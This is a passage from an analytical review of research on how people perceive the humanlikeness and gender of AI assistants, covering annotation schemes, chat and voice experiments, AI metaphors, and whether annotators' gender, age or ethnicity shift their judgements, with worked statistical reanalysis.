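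The two researchers labelled replies independently and settled disagreements by discussion, but the paper gives no agreement statistic. Readers can't tell whether both researchers independently labelled "I see" as implying a body or whether one persuaded the other. Karami and colleagues acknowledge that their classification was "inherently interpretive". Discussion is a reasonable way to build a set of categories, but it hides disagreements that might have shown an effect of the researchers' backgrounds.

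### One reply under seven schemes

The disclaimer "I'm just an AI, I don't have personal opinions or beliefs" can get different labels depending on which question the annotator is asked. Only the label from *Dehumanizing Machines* is published. The others come from applying each scheme's wording to the disclaimer.

| Scheme | Question | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) | Does it display sentience or claim a uniquely human activity? | No |
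| Gros and colleagues | Could a machine truthfully say it? | Yes |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Which of 14 behaviours are present? | First-person pronouns only |
| Pawar and colleagues | Which of nine behaviours are present? | None |
| Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues | What seems humanlike to you? | The word "I" |
| Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky | Does it come from a humanlike source? | Probably no |
| Karami and colleagues | Which humanlike behaviours appear? | Self-referential language |

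In the reply, the assistant claims no human activity and denies having a human trait, but the reply can still seem humanlike because of one pronoun. Even closely related studies treat such disclaimers differently. *HumT DumT*, which has the same first author as *Dehumanizing Machines*, lists a very similar reply ("I am an AI and do not have feelings") as an example of low humanlike tone.

The chatbot's claim that its older sister is its best friend would be easier to label. It counts as a personal relationship on both lists of behaviours and would probably seem humanlike to most people, and all four of its raters thought a chatbot could not truthfully say it. The label is somewhat uncertain only under the 2021 definition.

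### Do tight definitions miss what users perceive?

Tight definitions make it easier to compare assistants. If two companies' chatbots are tested a year apart, a count of how often each claims to have a family means the same thing both times, but annotators' impressions of what seems humanlike may have changed. One participant in *Dehumanizing Machines* said that using "I" is inherently human, "though it could be different someday".

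Ibrahim and colleagues tested their list of humanlike behaviours by having 1,101 participants chat for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Google's Gemini, one instructed to display the behaviours and the other to avoid them. Participants then answered four questions about how natural, humanlike, conscious and lifelike the chatbot seemed. The first version averaged 4.00 out of 5 and the second 3.25, so the listed behaviours do affect impressions, at least in combination. The list may still leave out much of what makes an assistant seem human.

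The second version was told to avoid "I" and never to imply that it had feelings, relationships or a body, but it still scored above the midpoint of the scale, with 3.01 for seeming humanlike and 3.71 for seeming natural. It may not have followed its instructions perfectly, but its fluent, relevant answers probably also made it seem less like a machine. Annotators using the list would not have recorded fluency or relevance.

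Definitions can also shift the influence of background from annotators to the people who write the guidelines, because annotators who apply a definition consistently will reproduce whatever its writers overlooked. The researchers drew their 14 behaviours from earlier studies, and they note that most such research concerns English and Western settings. They expect some behaviours, such as references to internal states, to carry over to other languages better than validation and empathy, for which norms vary between cultures.

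Giving annotators a written definition suits a study of what assistants claim about themselves, while a study of how assistants come across needs impressions from a varied group of people. Empathy doesn't fit neatly into either approach, because a written definition makes it look like a fact about the text, but annotators agree on it little more than they would by guessing.

### What the papers record about the people

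| People | Gender | Age | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gros and colleagues: 286 participants | 62% of surveys from men | 68% of surveys from people aged 30 to 49 | English-speaking |
| Ibrahim and colleagues: 37 annotators | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Ibrahim and colleagues: 1,101 participants | 538 female, 563 male | 18 to 90, average 36 | Proficient in English |
| Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues: 350 participants | Not given | Not given | English-speaking |
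| Pawar and colleagues: 2 annotators | One man, one woman | 25 to 32 | Not given |
| Karami and colleagues: 2 researchers | Not given | Not given | Not given |

None of these papers gives anyone's first language. *Dehumanizing Machines* included a background survey, but its questions were about people's use of AI and attitudes towards it.

The largest missed opportunity was probably to compare the 37 annotators. If three of them rated each turn, each annotator rated about 75 turns on average, which may be enough to show who found empathy in almost every turn and who rarely found it. With the annotators' genders and first languages, the researchers could have begun to check whether either was related to these tendencies.

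## Do women and men assign different genders to the same assistant?

Few experiments have compared women's and men's judgements of an assistant's gender. In two of the three described here, women rated the assistant as slightly more masculine than men did, and in the third the researchers found no difference. In all three, the wording of the replies or the sound of the voice affected judgements far more than the participant's gender did.

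### Chats with a model told how masculine to be

Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *A Cracked Mirror*, asked 1,060 US adults to judge the gender of language models in October 2026. Each participant had five three-minute text chats with one model, either GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5. For each chat, hidden instructions gave the model a random number from 0 ("very masculine") to 6 ("very feminine"), with 3 for "neither masculine nor feminine". The instructions contained no examples, so the model's style came from its training rather than from the researchers' ideas of how women and men write.

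Participants knew they were talking to an AI agent. They were not allowed to ask about its gender, and the model had instructions not to reveal one. The topic was also chosen at random from sports, relationships, commuting or anything the participant liked. After each chat, participants rated the agent on the same seven-point scale and explained their choice. The table shows the results for the 5,264 usable chats. The standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread around the average.

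| Prompt | Number given to the model | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very masculine | 0 | 1.76 | 1.44 |
| Moderately masculine | 1 | 1.98 | 1.36 |
| Slightly masculine | 2 | 2.27 | 1.40 |
| Neither masculine nor feminine | 3 | 2.73 | 1.30 |
| Slightly feminine | 4 | 3.52 | 1.34 |
| Moderately feminine | 5 | 3.88 | 1.45 |
| Very feminine | 6 | 4.27 | 1.49 |

The average rating rose with every step, but by only 2.51 points from one end of the scale to the other, while the prompts differed by 6. Fadaei and colleagues note that a moderate average could mean that most people found the chat moderate, or that they disagreed about it. Some participants also seemed reluctant to rely on stereotypes.

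With the "neither" prompt, the average was 2.73, slightly on the masculine side of the midpoint of 3. The difference of 0.27 is more than five times its standard error (the typical amount by which chance alone would shift such an average), so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Participants' explanations suggest what they were reacting to. Models with feminine prompts wrote longer replies, with interjections such as "aww" and endearments such as "sweetie", while those with masculine prompts wrote shorter, more direct replies. One participant described a partner with a masculine prompt as a "gym bro". Interests could outweigh style, as when a participant rated a partner with the "very feminine" prompt slightly masculine because it knew about mixed martial arts and sounded "like my husband or brother".

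### A small gap in the middle of the scale

Women and men gave similar average ratings at both ends of the scale. For the three middle prompts, from "slightly masculine" to "slightly feminine", women on average rated the assistant as more masculine than men did. The paper reports a statistical test of this gap only for the "neither" prompt, where p = 0.047. If women and men did not differ, a gap at least this large would turn up about 5 times in 100.

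The p-value doesn't show how large the gap was, but it allows an estimate. If women and men received the "neither" prompt in proportion to their numbers, about 407 of its 737 ratings came from women and 313 from men. A p-value of 0.047 corresponds to a gap of 1.99 standard errors, so:

gap ≈ 1.99 × 1.30 × √(1/407 + 1/313) ≈ 0.19 points

On this estimate, women's ratings averaged about 2.65 and men's about 2.84, so both groups leaned masculine. The 95% confidence interval for the gap, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from almost zero to about 0.39. If a woman and a man were picked at random, the woman's rating would be more masculine about 54% of the time, counting each tie as half.

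Fadaei and colleagues did not set out to study this gap. They registered a plan before collecting data, but the paper's three research questions concern the prompt, the topic and the model, and the supplement presents the comparisons by participants' gender as descriptive. They chose the number of participants to estimate each model's average rating for each prompt to within 0.30 points, a margin wider than the gap.

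Some participants also contributed more than one rating to the comparison, because each chat's prompt was drawn independently and one person could get the "neither" prompt more than once. The 737 ratings probably came from about 550 people. An ordinary t-test treats every rating as independent, so it overstates the certainty of the result if one person's ratings tend to be similar. Fadaei and colleagues allowed for this when they analysed the shape of the overall curve, but they describe the gender comparison only as a two-sided t-test.

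The likely size of the problem can be worked out. For any rating, the same person had four other chats, each with a one-in-seven chance of the same prompt. If ρ is the correlation between one person's ratings, the correction is roughly:

true variance of the gap = (1 + 4ρ/7) × variance assumed by the t-test

In a pilot study, ρ was only 0.011, which would leave p at about 0.048. The researchers assumed a cautious 0.20 when planning the main study, which would raise p to about 0.06. Repeated ratings therefore make little difference to the strength of the evidence, though they could move the result across the conventional 0.05 threshold.

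The number of possible comparisons matters more, because women and men might differ on any of the seven prompts. If there were no real differences and the seven tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of comparisons, gives 0.33 for all seven prompts and 0.14 for the middle three. However, the midpoint is an obvious place to look, and a researcher who had planned only that test in advance would not need the correction.

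The best evidence for a real gap is its consistency. Women's average ratings were more masculine than men's for all three middle prompts with each of the three models. Each participant used only one model, so three separate groups showed the pattern. The gap was small for GPT-5.5 and larger for the other two models. However, none of the research questions had singled out those three prompts.

Even if the gap is real, it might not be confined to the middle. Showing that it is would require testing whether the gap differs between prompts, and the paper reports no such test. A constant gap of 0.1 points could look larger at some prompts and disappear at others by chance.

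The most important limitation for anyone recruiting annotators is that women and men judged different replies, because the models were responding to what each participant wrote. Women and men averaged almost the same number of exchanges per chat (5.62 and 5.63), but they may have raised different subjects or written in different styles. The gap could therefore come from how women and men read the replies or from differences in the replies themselves. Showing the saved chats to new groups of women and men would separate these explanations. Only a difference in reading would carry over to annotators, who all label the same replies.

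### Participants who were neither women nor men

Fifteen participants identified as non-binary, three as genderfluid and one as agender. Fadaei and colleagues decided that it would be irresponsible to plot these 19 people's ratings alongside those of 585 women and 450 men, and put them in a separate chart in the supplement. That decision was justified, because 19 people with five chats each provide only about 14 ratings per prompt. Given the spread of ratings for the "neither" prompt, an average of 14 ratings has a margin of error of about ±0.7 points, more than three times the estimated gap between women and men.

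A sample that mirrors the US population will usually have this problem, so researchers have to recruit non-binary people deliberately to compare them with women and men. Reina, Guidi and Parlangeli (2026) did this for *The design of neutrality*, in which 359 women, men and non-binary people rated computer-generated faces. Non-binary participants gave lower ratings than both other groups on every measure, including likeability. Adjusting for participants' prejudices about women and men removed much of this difference. The study did not measure perceived gender, but the result suggests that attitudes can partly explain differences between gender groups.

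Recruitment records can also hide these participants. Another six people in the chat experiment preferred not to state their gender, bringing the number who chose neither "male" nor "female" to 25. Prolific, the company that recruited them, had recorded 24 of the 25 as male or female. The rating scale also posed a problem because it ran only from masculine to feminine. One participant noted that their answer ignored non-binary presentations of gender.

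### Two experiments with voices

In *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants*, Mahmood and Huang (2023) compared 21 women and 19 men recruited around a university. Each participant ordered items from six assistants on a mock smart speaker, while an experimenter chose the replies. Two assistants had a feminine voice, two a masculine one and two an "ambiguous" one, which was the masculine voice raised by two semitones. Every assistant confused two words that sound alike, such as "flour" and "flower", and then either apologised or offered a $10 credit.

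Participants rated each voice from 1 (feminine) to 5 (masculine). Men heard the voices as more feminine than women did, with an average rating of 3.17 compared with women's 3.45 (F(1,38) = 5.96, p = .019). Participants' gender accounted for about 14% of the variation in their average ratings. The analysis grouped each person's six ratings together, so it avoided the repetition problem in the chat experiment.

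The researchers suggest that men may be more used to feminine commercial assistants, but women use Alexa and Siri too. The difference could also be due to chance. None of the study's three hypotheses concerned it, and the ratings were meant to check that the voices sounded as intended. The researchers also tested whether participants' gender affected 11 other outcomes, including warmth and humanlikeness. Of the 12 tests, only this one and the one showing that men were more likely to interrupt during an error had p-values below .05. If there were no real effects, 12 independent tests would have a 46% chance of producing at least one such result. A Bonferroni correction would raise the p-value of .019 to .23.

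Missing questionnaire answers are less of a concern. The researchers filled them in with statistical estimates for nine trials, eight of them men's, in which participants had not correctly identified the assistant's error. These estimates could explain the whole difference between women and men only if each of the men's eight ratings were wrong by about four points, the full width of the scale.

Mooshammer and Etzrodt (2022), in *Gender Ambiguity in Voice-Based Assistants*, tested whether listeners' gender affects which gender they assign to an assistant. They had 343 German speakers, 58% of them women, listen online to an assistant called Kim, a name that German speakers give to both girls and boys. Each person heard a male, female or ambiguous voice present a fact about airplanes, love or penguins. The researchers made all three voices from one synthetic voice by adjusting its pitch and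 resonances. Resonances differ between women and men because men's vocal tracts are longer on average.

Participants rated the voice's gender from 1 (male) to 5 (female). Among the 113 people who heard the ambiguous voice, the listener's gender had no detectable effect on the rating (F(1,106) = 0.02, p = .898). The analysis accounted for the topic and for the listener's age and stereotypes about women and men.

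The experiment had only 113 listeners, so it could have missed a modest difference. If women made up 58% of this group too, the margin of error for the gap between women and men was about plus or minus half a point. The result is evidence against a large gap, but it doesn't rule out one of 0.28, the average difference that Mahmood and Huang found.

| | Fadaei and colleagues | Mahmood and Huang | Mooshammer and Etzrodt |
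|---|---|---|---|
| What participants judged | Text chats, "neither" prompt | Feminine, masculine and ambiguous voices | One ambiguous voice |
| Language | English | English | German |
| People compared | About 550 | 21 women, 19 men | 113, probably about 58% women |
| Scale | Seven points | Five points | Five points |
| How much more masculine women's ratings were | About 0.19 | 0.28 | Close to 0, give or take 0.5 |
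| Gap as a share of the scale's length | 3% | 7% | Close to 0 |
| p-value | .047 | .019 | .898 |

The experiments also differed in ways that could have affected the results. Participants who used all six shopping assistants could compare the voices, while Kim's listeners heard only one. The shopping assistants' "ambiguous" voice averaged 3.25 in a pilot with 16 people but 3.93 in the main experiment, so most participants probably heard it as masculine. Kim's ambiguous voice averaged 2.82, close to the midpoint of 3.

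Mooshammer and Etzrodt had a theoretical reason to expect a difference, because earlier research suggests that people are quick to exclude ambiguous cases from their own group. Men would then tend to hear an ambiguous voice as a woman's, and women would tend to hear it as a man's. The gap is in this direction in both of the other experiments, but not in Mooshammer and Etzrodt's. They suggest that listeners may already place any assistant outside their own group because it is a machine, in which case its gender would make little difference.

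### ChatGPT as a man by default

Women and men probably share a tendency to think of a chatbot as male when nothing indicates otherwise, and any difference between them is small by comparison. *ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female* (Wong and Kim, 2023) demonstrated this tendency in five experiments with 1,552 people. In the first, participants watched a video of ChatGPT doing a task such as explaining evolution or helping with code. Of those who had to choose between "male" and "female", 75% chose "male".

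Other participants had to give ChatGPT a human first name and state the name's gender. Among those who had received almost no information about ChatGPT, 81% of the names with a stated gender were male. The most common name was Chad, perhaps because it sounds like "ChatGPT", but the figure was still 78% after the researchers removed every name beginning with "Ch".

The tendency to see ChatGPT as male depends on what it is doing. When a video showed it giving emotional support, only 31% of participants leaned towards "male". Wong and Kim attribute this to people associating men with competence and women with warmth, so that ChatGPT seems male when it summarises an article and female when it comforts someone.

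They did not report women's and men's answers separately. About half of the participants in the first experiment were men, so even if every man who faced the two-way choice had answered "male", roughly half of the women must have done so too for the total to reach 75%. This rules out men generally seeing ChatGPT as male while most women saw it as female. The two groups could still differ greatly or not at all, since the same total could come from all of the men and about half of the women, or from 75% of each group.

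The answers depended heavily on the options offered. When another group could choose "male", "neutral" or "female", 93% chose "neutral", 7% "male" and nobody "female". If annotators must label every reply as a woman's or a man's, their labels will reflect slight leanings that most of them would not report if they could choose "neutral". These leanings may differ between female and male annotators.

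The paper describes an eight-point scale from 1 ("definitely female") to 8 ("definitely male"), but interprets an average of 4.00, which is below the midpoint of 4.5, as a lean towards male. The results make sense only if the scale ran the other way. The two-way choices and the names show the same tendency and do not depend on this scale.

Fadaei and colleagues cite similar findings by Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), who observed a male default for gender-neutral chatbots with both direct and indirect measures, although the chatbot's occupation could affect it. The average of 2.73 that Fadaei and colleagues found for the "neither" prompt fits this pattern, but they caution that it isn't a true default because they had told the models to avoid both masculine and feminine language.

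A female name and voice can reverse the tendency. *Is Alexa female, male, or neutral?* (Fortunati, Edwards and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 655 people in the US and Italy, and 80% identified Alexa as female, but only a minority used feminine pronouns when they wrote about it. The same person's answer about the same assistant can therefore depend on how researchers ask about gender.

### Does ambiguity let the reader's gender in?

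A man with a deep voice who calls himself a father leaves listeners little to decide. When the cues are weak or contradictory, listeners have to rely more on their own expectations, so this is where differences between women and men should be easiest to see. A simple model shows why:

log-odds of answering "male" = strength of the cues + the person's own lean

Log-odds are another way of writing a probability, with 0 for 50% and positive numbers for anything higher. Suppose the log-odds of answering "male" are +0.2 for women and −0.2 for men when there are no cues. Then 55% of women and 45% of men will answer "male". If cues add 4 to both groups' log-odds, 98.5% of women and 97.8% of men will. The difference in log-odds is the same in both cases, but the gap in percentages shrinks from ten points to less than one.

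The voice ratings collected by Mahmood and Huang partly fit this model. On a scale from 1 to 5, the feminine voice averaged 1.14 and the masculine voice 4.89, so nearly everyone gave them the lowest and highest scores, and women and men could hardly disagree. The difference between women's and men's ratings averaged 0.28 across the three voices, for a total of 0.84. At most about 0.27 of this total could come from the feminine voice and about 0.23 from the masculine voice, because larger differences would require ratings beyond the ends of the scale. At least a third of a point must therefore have come from the ambiguous voice.

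The test of whether the gap between women's and men's ratings varied between voices gave p = .063, which is suggestive at best. Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because ratings of the two clearly gendered voices fall near the ends of the scale, where women and men have little room to differ whatever their expectations.

Kim's listeners disagreed much more about the ambiguous voice than about the others, as the model predicts. Its ratings had a standard deviation of 1.26, compared with 0.69 for the male voice and 0.34 for the female one. Only 20% of listeners chose the midpoint, while 46% leaned towards male and 34% towards female. The midpoint was labelled "neither/I cannot judge", so that 20% may include people who were merely unsure. However, listeners' ratings of the ambiguous voice had no detectable relation to their gender.

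The chat experiment fits the model less well than it first appears to. Women and men agreed most at the ends of the scale, as the model predicts if "very masculine" and "very feminine" prompts produce unmistakable text, but participants still disagreed about those chats. The standard deviation was 1.44 for "very masculine" and 1.49 for "very feminine", both higher than the 1.30 for "neither". The average ratings of 1.76 and 4.27 were also well inside the scale, which left plenty of room for women and men to differ. If ambiguity were enough to produce a gap between them, it should have appeared at the ends as well.

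English text may rarely signal gender as strongly as a voice does. The English word "I" doesn't suggest a gender, but *Silver-Tongued and Sundry* (2024) found that ChatGPT can seem feminine or masculine depending on which Japanese word for "I" it uses. In the English chats, participants had to judge from tone and subject matter, and they sometimes doubted their own reasoning. One considered an interest in football masculine, then remembered that she had watched a game the day before.

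The topic of conversation can also be a gender cue. With masculine prompts, chats about sports received the most masculine ratings and chats about relationships the least masculine. Fadaei and colleagues cite *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text* (Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues, 2016) as evidence that topic can affect how readers perceive gender in human writing, but not as evidence that the reader's own gender does.

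Mooshammer and Etzrodt found that whether Kim talked about airplanes, love or penguins had no significant effect on how listeners rated the gender of the ambiguous voice (p = .361). But listeners who considered their topic female rated the voice about two points more female than those who considered it male. This doesn't show that their impression of the topic changed how they heard the voice, because the researchers assigned topics at random but not impressions. A voice that sounds female to someone may also make the topic seem more female.

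Age was the only personal characteristic that significantly affected how people heard the ambiguous voice, and older listeners tended to hear it as more female. But the evidence for this effect (p = .048) is about as weak as the evidence for a gap between women and men in the chat experiment.

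## Do gender, age and ethnicity change how humanlike an assistant seems?

The experiments on perceived gender don't show whether women and men differ in how humanlike they find an assistant, because a voice can sound clearly female and still sound like a machine. In the largest study on the subject, women, older people and people of colour described AI in more human terms than others did, but these participants were describing AI in general. When people rated a particular assistant, researchers found no significant difference between women and men, though they could have missed a small one.

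### 11,790 metaphors for AI

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,000 US adults a month for the best metaphor for how AI works, in 12 of the months between May 2023 and August 2024. Participants completed the sentence "AI is like ... because ..." in their own words. The researchers discarded 276 answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's answers to the same question, and analysed 11,790 metaphors.

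About 10% of the metaphors compared AI to a tool such as a calculator, another 10% to a brain and 9% to a search engine. Less common comparisons included a teacher, a child, a dog, a god and a thief. To measure how human each metaphor made AI seem, the researchers adapted a method that Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, had developed for research papers and news headlines. A program replaces the word "AI" with a blank, and a language model called RoBERTa estimates how likely each possible word is to fill it:

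AnthroScore = log [(probability of "he" + probability of "she") / probability of "it"]

For the metaphor "AI is a teacher", the program compares how likely different pronouns are in "___ is a teacher". "He" is much more likely than "it". If the model gave "he" a probability of 0.20, "she" 0.10 and "it" 0.05 (invented figures), the ratio of "he" and "she" combined to "it" would be 6. The score is the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 1.8, and any score above zero counts as anthropomorphic. "AI is a library" would normally score below zero, because people call a library "it".

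On this measure, women and non-binary people gave anthropomorphic metaphors more often than men did, people of colour more often than white people, and people over about 37 more often than younger ones. The paper charts these differences and marks them as statistically significant, but gives no effect sizes in the main text or appendix. With this many metaphors, even a gap of two percentage points in any of these comparisons would be significant, whatever the overall rate.

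The groups are also broad. The researchers compared men with everyone else, 97% of whom were women, so we can conclude very little about non-binary people. "People of colour" also combines Black, Asian, Hispanic and several smaller groups.

Women and non-binary people used metaphors for AI that were more human but implied less warmth and competence. In a regression, they also scored 0.22 points lower on a trust index made from three five-point questions. People can describe AI as a person and still dislike it, as the comparison with a thief suggests.

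### What "he", "she" and "it" can measure

English speakers use "he" and "she" for pets, gods and genies as well as for people, so AnthroScore measures something closer to whether a metaphor makes AI seem alive. Comparisons with animals and gods scored relatively high, as did comparisons with friends and teachers. The score is closer to the animacy label of Coll Ardanuy and colleagues than to the humanness label kept in the 2021 study.

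People of colour were more likely than white participants to compare AI to a genie or a god, and white participants were more likely to compare it to a search engine. If RoBERTa predicts "he" for a genie, and one group mentions genies and gods two percentage points more often, that alone could produce a significant gap in AnthroScore, even if the group doesn't think AI resembles a human being.

Participants' metaphors don't explain the gender difference as clearly. Women and non-binary people mentioned robots and genies more often than men did, while men more often mentioned search engines and computers, but also teachers. When the researchers divided participants by both gender and ethnicity, white men's top three metaphors included "genie" and "robot".

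Grammar can affect the score too. One participant wrote that AI is like an assistant, and another that it is like having a personal assistant. The ideas are nearly the same, but the second probably scores lower because "He is like having a personal assistant" is not an ordinary sentence, unlike "He is like an assistant". Groups that phrase their metaphors differently could therefore get different scores while holding the same view of AI. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues suggest that the gender difference may partly reflect how women and men express themselves.

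The original evidence that AnthroScore matches human judgement came from two of its authors, who labelled 400 sentences about technology without seeing the scores. On the 300 sentences chosen at random, their agreement (kappa) was 0.40. They discussed their disagreements, labelled the sentences again and reached 0.87. Sentences they had labelled anthropomorphic were more likely to have above-average scores, but the labels and scores did not always match. For instance, they decided that saying a system "learns" patterns from data does not make it seem humanlike, yet "learn" was one of the verbs most typical of high-scoring sentences. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues caution that two experts' judgements may not represent how people in general perceive such language, and that the method may need further validation in other contexts.

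They also warn that language models reflect social biases. Whether RoBERTa gives "he" or "she" the higher probability for a teacher doesn't affect the score, because the formula adds the two probabilities. But the score does depend on which people or things RoBERTa tends to refer to with a personal pronoun. In the 2021 study, too, users' pronouns did not match the humanness labels.

### Ratings of a particular assistant

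In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with the same chatbot and rate it from "completely machine-like" to "completely humanlike". Women's and men's ratings did not differ significantly.

Mahmood and Huang also asked their 40 participants to rate how human each shopping assistant sounded, and the participant's gender had no detectable effect on the ratings (F(1,38) = 0.90, p = .348). Their results table lists two average humanlikeness ratings for the ambiguous voice, 2.59 and 3.93. The second is evidently that voice's perceived-gender rating, misplaced in the table, and the error doesn't affect this test.

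These results may not conflict with the metaphor study at all. A difference between two groups becomes significant at the 0.05 level when it exceeds roughly:

t × √(1/people in the first group + 1/people in the second group)

Here t is about 2, and the result is in standard deviations. The figures below assume that half the ten-country sample were women and that all genders gave usable metaphors at the same rate.

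| Study | People compared | Smallest significant gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues | About 5,420 men, 6,370 others | 0.04 |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | About 550 women, 550 men | 0.12 |
| Mahmood and Huang | 21 women, 19 men | 0.64 |

If women found AI more humanlike than men did by 0.05 standard deviations, the metaphor study would probably detect the difference, but the ten-country study and the voice experiment would probably miss it. A difference that small would hardly matter to anyone recruiting annotators. The ten-country result is good evidence against a large difference across the whole sample, but the voice experiment would have missed even a fairly large one.

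The studies also differed in whether they asked about AI in general or about a chatbot the participants had just talked to. People asked how AI works may think of a film robot, a news story about stolen artwork or a program they have never used, but after a conversation they have something more specific to judge. When the participants in ten countries explained why the chatbot had or hadn't seemed human, 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed and fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Women and men may hold different general ideas about AI and still react similarly to a fluent reply.

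A third possibility is that the difference exists in the US but not in most of the other countries. The ten-country sample included only 200 Americans, too few to detect a small gap between women and men.

### Age and ethnicity

The evidence for an effect of age is stronger, because two quite different methods point the same way. In the ten-country study, ratings of humanlikeness rose with age and then fell:

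predicted rating = constant + 0.058 × age − 0.0006 × age²

The curve peaks at age 0.058 / (2 × 0.0006), or about 48. Because the published coefficients are rounded, the peak could be from about 45 to 53. On this curve, a 20-year-old's rating is about half a point lower than a 48-year-old's on the five-point scale, and a 70-year-old's is about 0.3 points lower.

The metaphor study's results fit the rising part of the curve. Participants aged 38 or over were more likely than younger ones to compare AI to a friend. Younger participants more often compared it to a search engine or a mirror, but also to a child or an animal. The older group was mostly middle-aged, since people aged 65 or over made up less than 3% of the sample in almost every month, compared with about a fifth of US adults.

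Neither study shows that age itself is the cause. People in their twenties and fifties also differ in how they use AI and what they used before it. The lower ratings at older ages in the ten-country study could also partly reflect nationality, unless the analysis controlled for it. Ratings were lower in Germany and Japan, where people are much older on average, than in Nigeria and Egypt.

Gros and colleagues asked people whether a machine could truthfully give a certain reply, and those over 50 were more doubtful. This is compatible with their finding the machine more humanlike, because a claim that only a person could truthfully make is likely to sound human.

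The evidence on ethnicity comes only from the metaphors, and timing may explain part of the difference. White people made up about 72% of participants in the first six months and about 61% after that. Meanwhile, the share of anthropomorphic metaphors rose by about a third. People of colour were therefore more likely to have answered when everyone's metaphors were becoming more human. Timing would account for less than one percentage point, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The comparisons between groups also didn't adjust for how often people used AI.

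### Does a system seem more human to someone of its own gender?

Even if women and men give the same ratings on average, they might react differently to female and male voices. *'If you sound like me, you must be more human'* (Eyssel, Kuchenbrandt and colleagues, 2012) tested this with a robot whose voice was either female or male, and either human-like or robot-like. Participants judged a robot of their own gender more positively and felt closer to it. They also attributed more human qualities to it, but only when its voice was human-like. The researchers suggest that people project themselves onto a robot that resembles them.

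To test this idea, a researcher has to separate the match between listener and voice from any general preference. Women may give higher ratings than men to everything, and one voice may simply be better made than the other. Both problems cancel out in this calculation:

matching effect = ½ × [(women's rating of the female voice − women's rating of the male voice) + (men's rating of the male voice − men's rating of the female voice)]

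Suppose women rate the female voice 3.6 for humanlikeness and the male voice 3.2, while men rate them 3.3 and 3.5. The matching effect is then ½ × (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.3 points. Two female annotators would rate the assistant with the female voice as more humanlike, and two male annotators would do the opposite. If the effect is real, the annotators' gender could therefore decide which assistant ranks first. A team with equal numbers of women and men would largely remove the problem, since it would rate the female and male voices almost the same, at 3.45 and 3.35.

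The same arithmetic limits what research on robots' gender alone can show. *Robot's Gendering Trouble* (Perugia and Lisy, 2022) reviewed studies of humanoid robots and concluded that a robot's gender affects how people stereotype it but not how much they like or accept it. This is compatible with the 2012 experiment, because if women prefer female robots and men prefer male ones, the preferences can cancel out in a mixed sample.

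*Activating elicited agent knowledge*, a second paper from the same year by Eyssel, Kuchenbrandt and colleagues, reports that a robot's voice clearly influenced people's judgements, particularly when the researchers took participants' gender into account. It shares four authors with the first paper and varies the same two features of the robot's voice, so it may not be independent support.

In a later study with assistants instead of robots, Mahmood and Huang detected no difference between women and men in how the voice affected perceived humanlikeness (F(2,76) = 1.26, p = .291). Such a difference would be expected if people found voices of their own gender more humanlike. The study had forty participants, too few to rule out a modest effect. If the effect depends on a humanlike voice, the voices may also have been too artificial to produce it. On a scale from 1 (robotic) to 5 (human), the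 feminine voice averaged 3.36 and the masculine voice 2.96.

That difference between the voices was significant, but it doesn't show that female voices sound more human, because the two voices came from different text-to-speech websites and one site may have had better software. Any annotation study that compares one female voice with one male voice has the same weakness.

Other researchers have looked for effects of shared gender on vocal alignment, people's tendency to shift their pronunciation towards that of the other speaker. *Embodiment and gender interact in alignment to TTS voices* (Cohn, Jonell and colleagues) measured alignment with the same synthetic voices on three devices: an Amazon Echo speaker, a small robot called Nao and a human-like robot head called Furhat. Women aligned least with female voices on the Echo, more on Nao and most on Furhat. Men aligned less with male voices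 on the Echo than on the two robots, with no difference between the robots.

So when the device's voice matched their own gender, people's speech responded to how human the device looked. This fits the idea that shared gender strengthens the effect of humanlike cues. But vocal alignment is mostly automatic, so someone may imitate a voice without judging it to be human, and annotators who read transcripts have no voice to imitate.

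Hackney, Zangari and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions*, tested something closer to the projection that might explain the 2012 result. Each of their 388 participants heard two artificial voices of the same gender, one modelled on an introvert and the other on an extrovert, and judged each voice's personality. Participants tended to perceive the first voice they heard as similar to themselves in personality. This tendency came mainly from men, especially when they heard male voices.

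If shared gender always encouraged projection, women should also have projected onto female voices. However, the study had only one voice for each combination of gender and personality, and the researchers made all four from 11 usable recordings, so a difference between female and male voices could come from the particular voices they chose. They also did not measure humanlikeness, so a man who heard a male voice as introverted like himself may still have thought it sounded like a machine.

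### Which findings apply to annotation?

Findings about people's general attitudes to AI are relevant to annotation only if those attitudes also affect how people read individual replies. Some studies that used specific outputs measured something other than humanness.

| Study | What people responded to | What the researchers measured | Relevance to humanness labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues | AI in general | Pronouns that fit a metaphor | Indirect: a general attitude |
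| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Their own chat with a chatbot | Humanlikeness rating | Direct, but each person judged different replies |
| Mahmood and Huang | Assistants with largely scripted replies | Humanlikeness rating | Direct, but with only 40 people |
| Eyssel and colleagues | A robot's voice | Human qualities attributed to the robot | Fairly direct for voices, less so for text |
| Cohn and colleagues | Synthetic voices on three devices | Changes in people's own speech | Indirect: behaviour, not a judgement |
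| Hackney and colleagues | Four artificial voices | Perceived personality | Indirect: no measure of humanness |

Even the directly relevant studies asked participants for their own impressions, which may differ more than labels based on a written definition.

Even if the differences in the metaphor study did carry over to labels, they would not show whether the two annotators of 2021 were inclined to give more humanness labels or fewer. Their gender would predict more, but being white and about 30 would predict fewer, and the study gives no effect sizes to show which influence would be stronger.

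## Does language background change these judgements?

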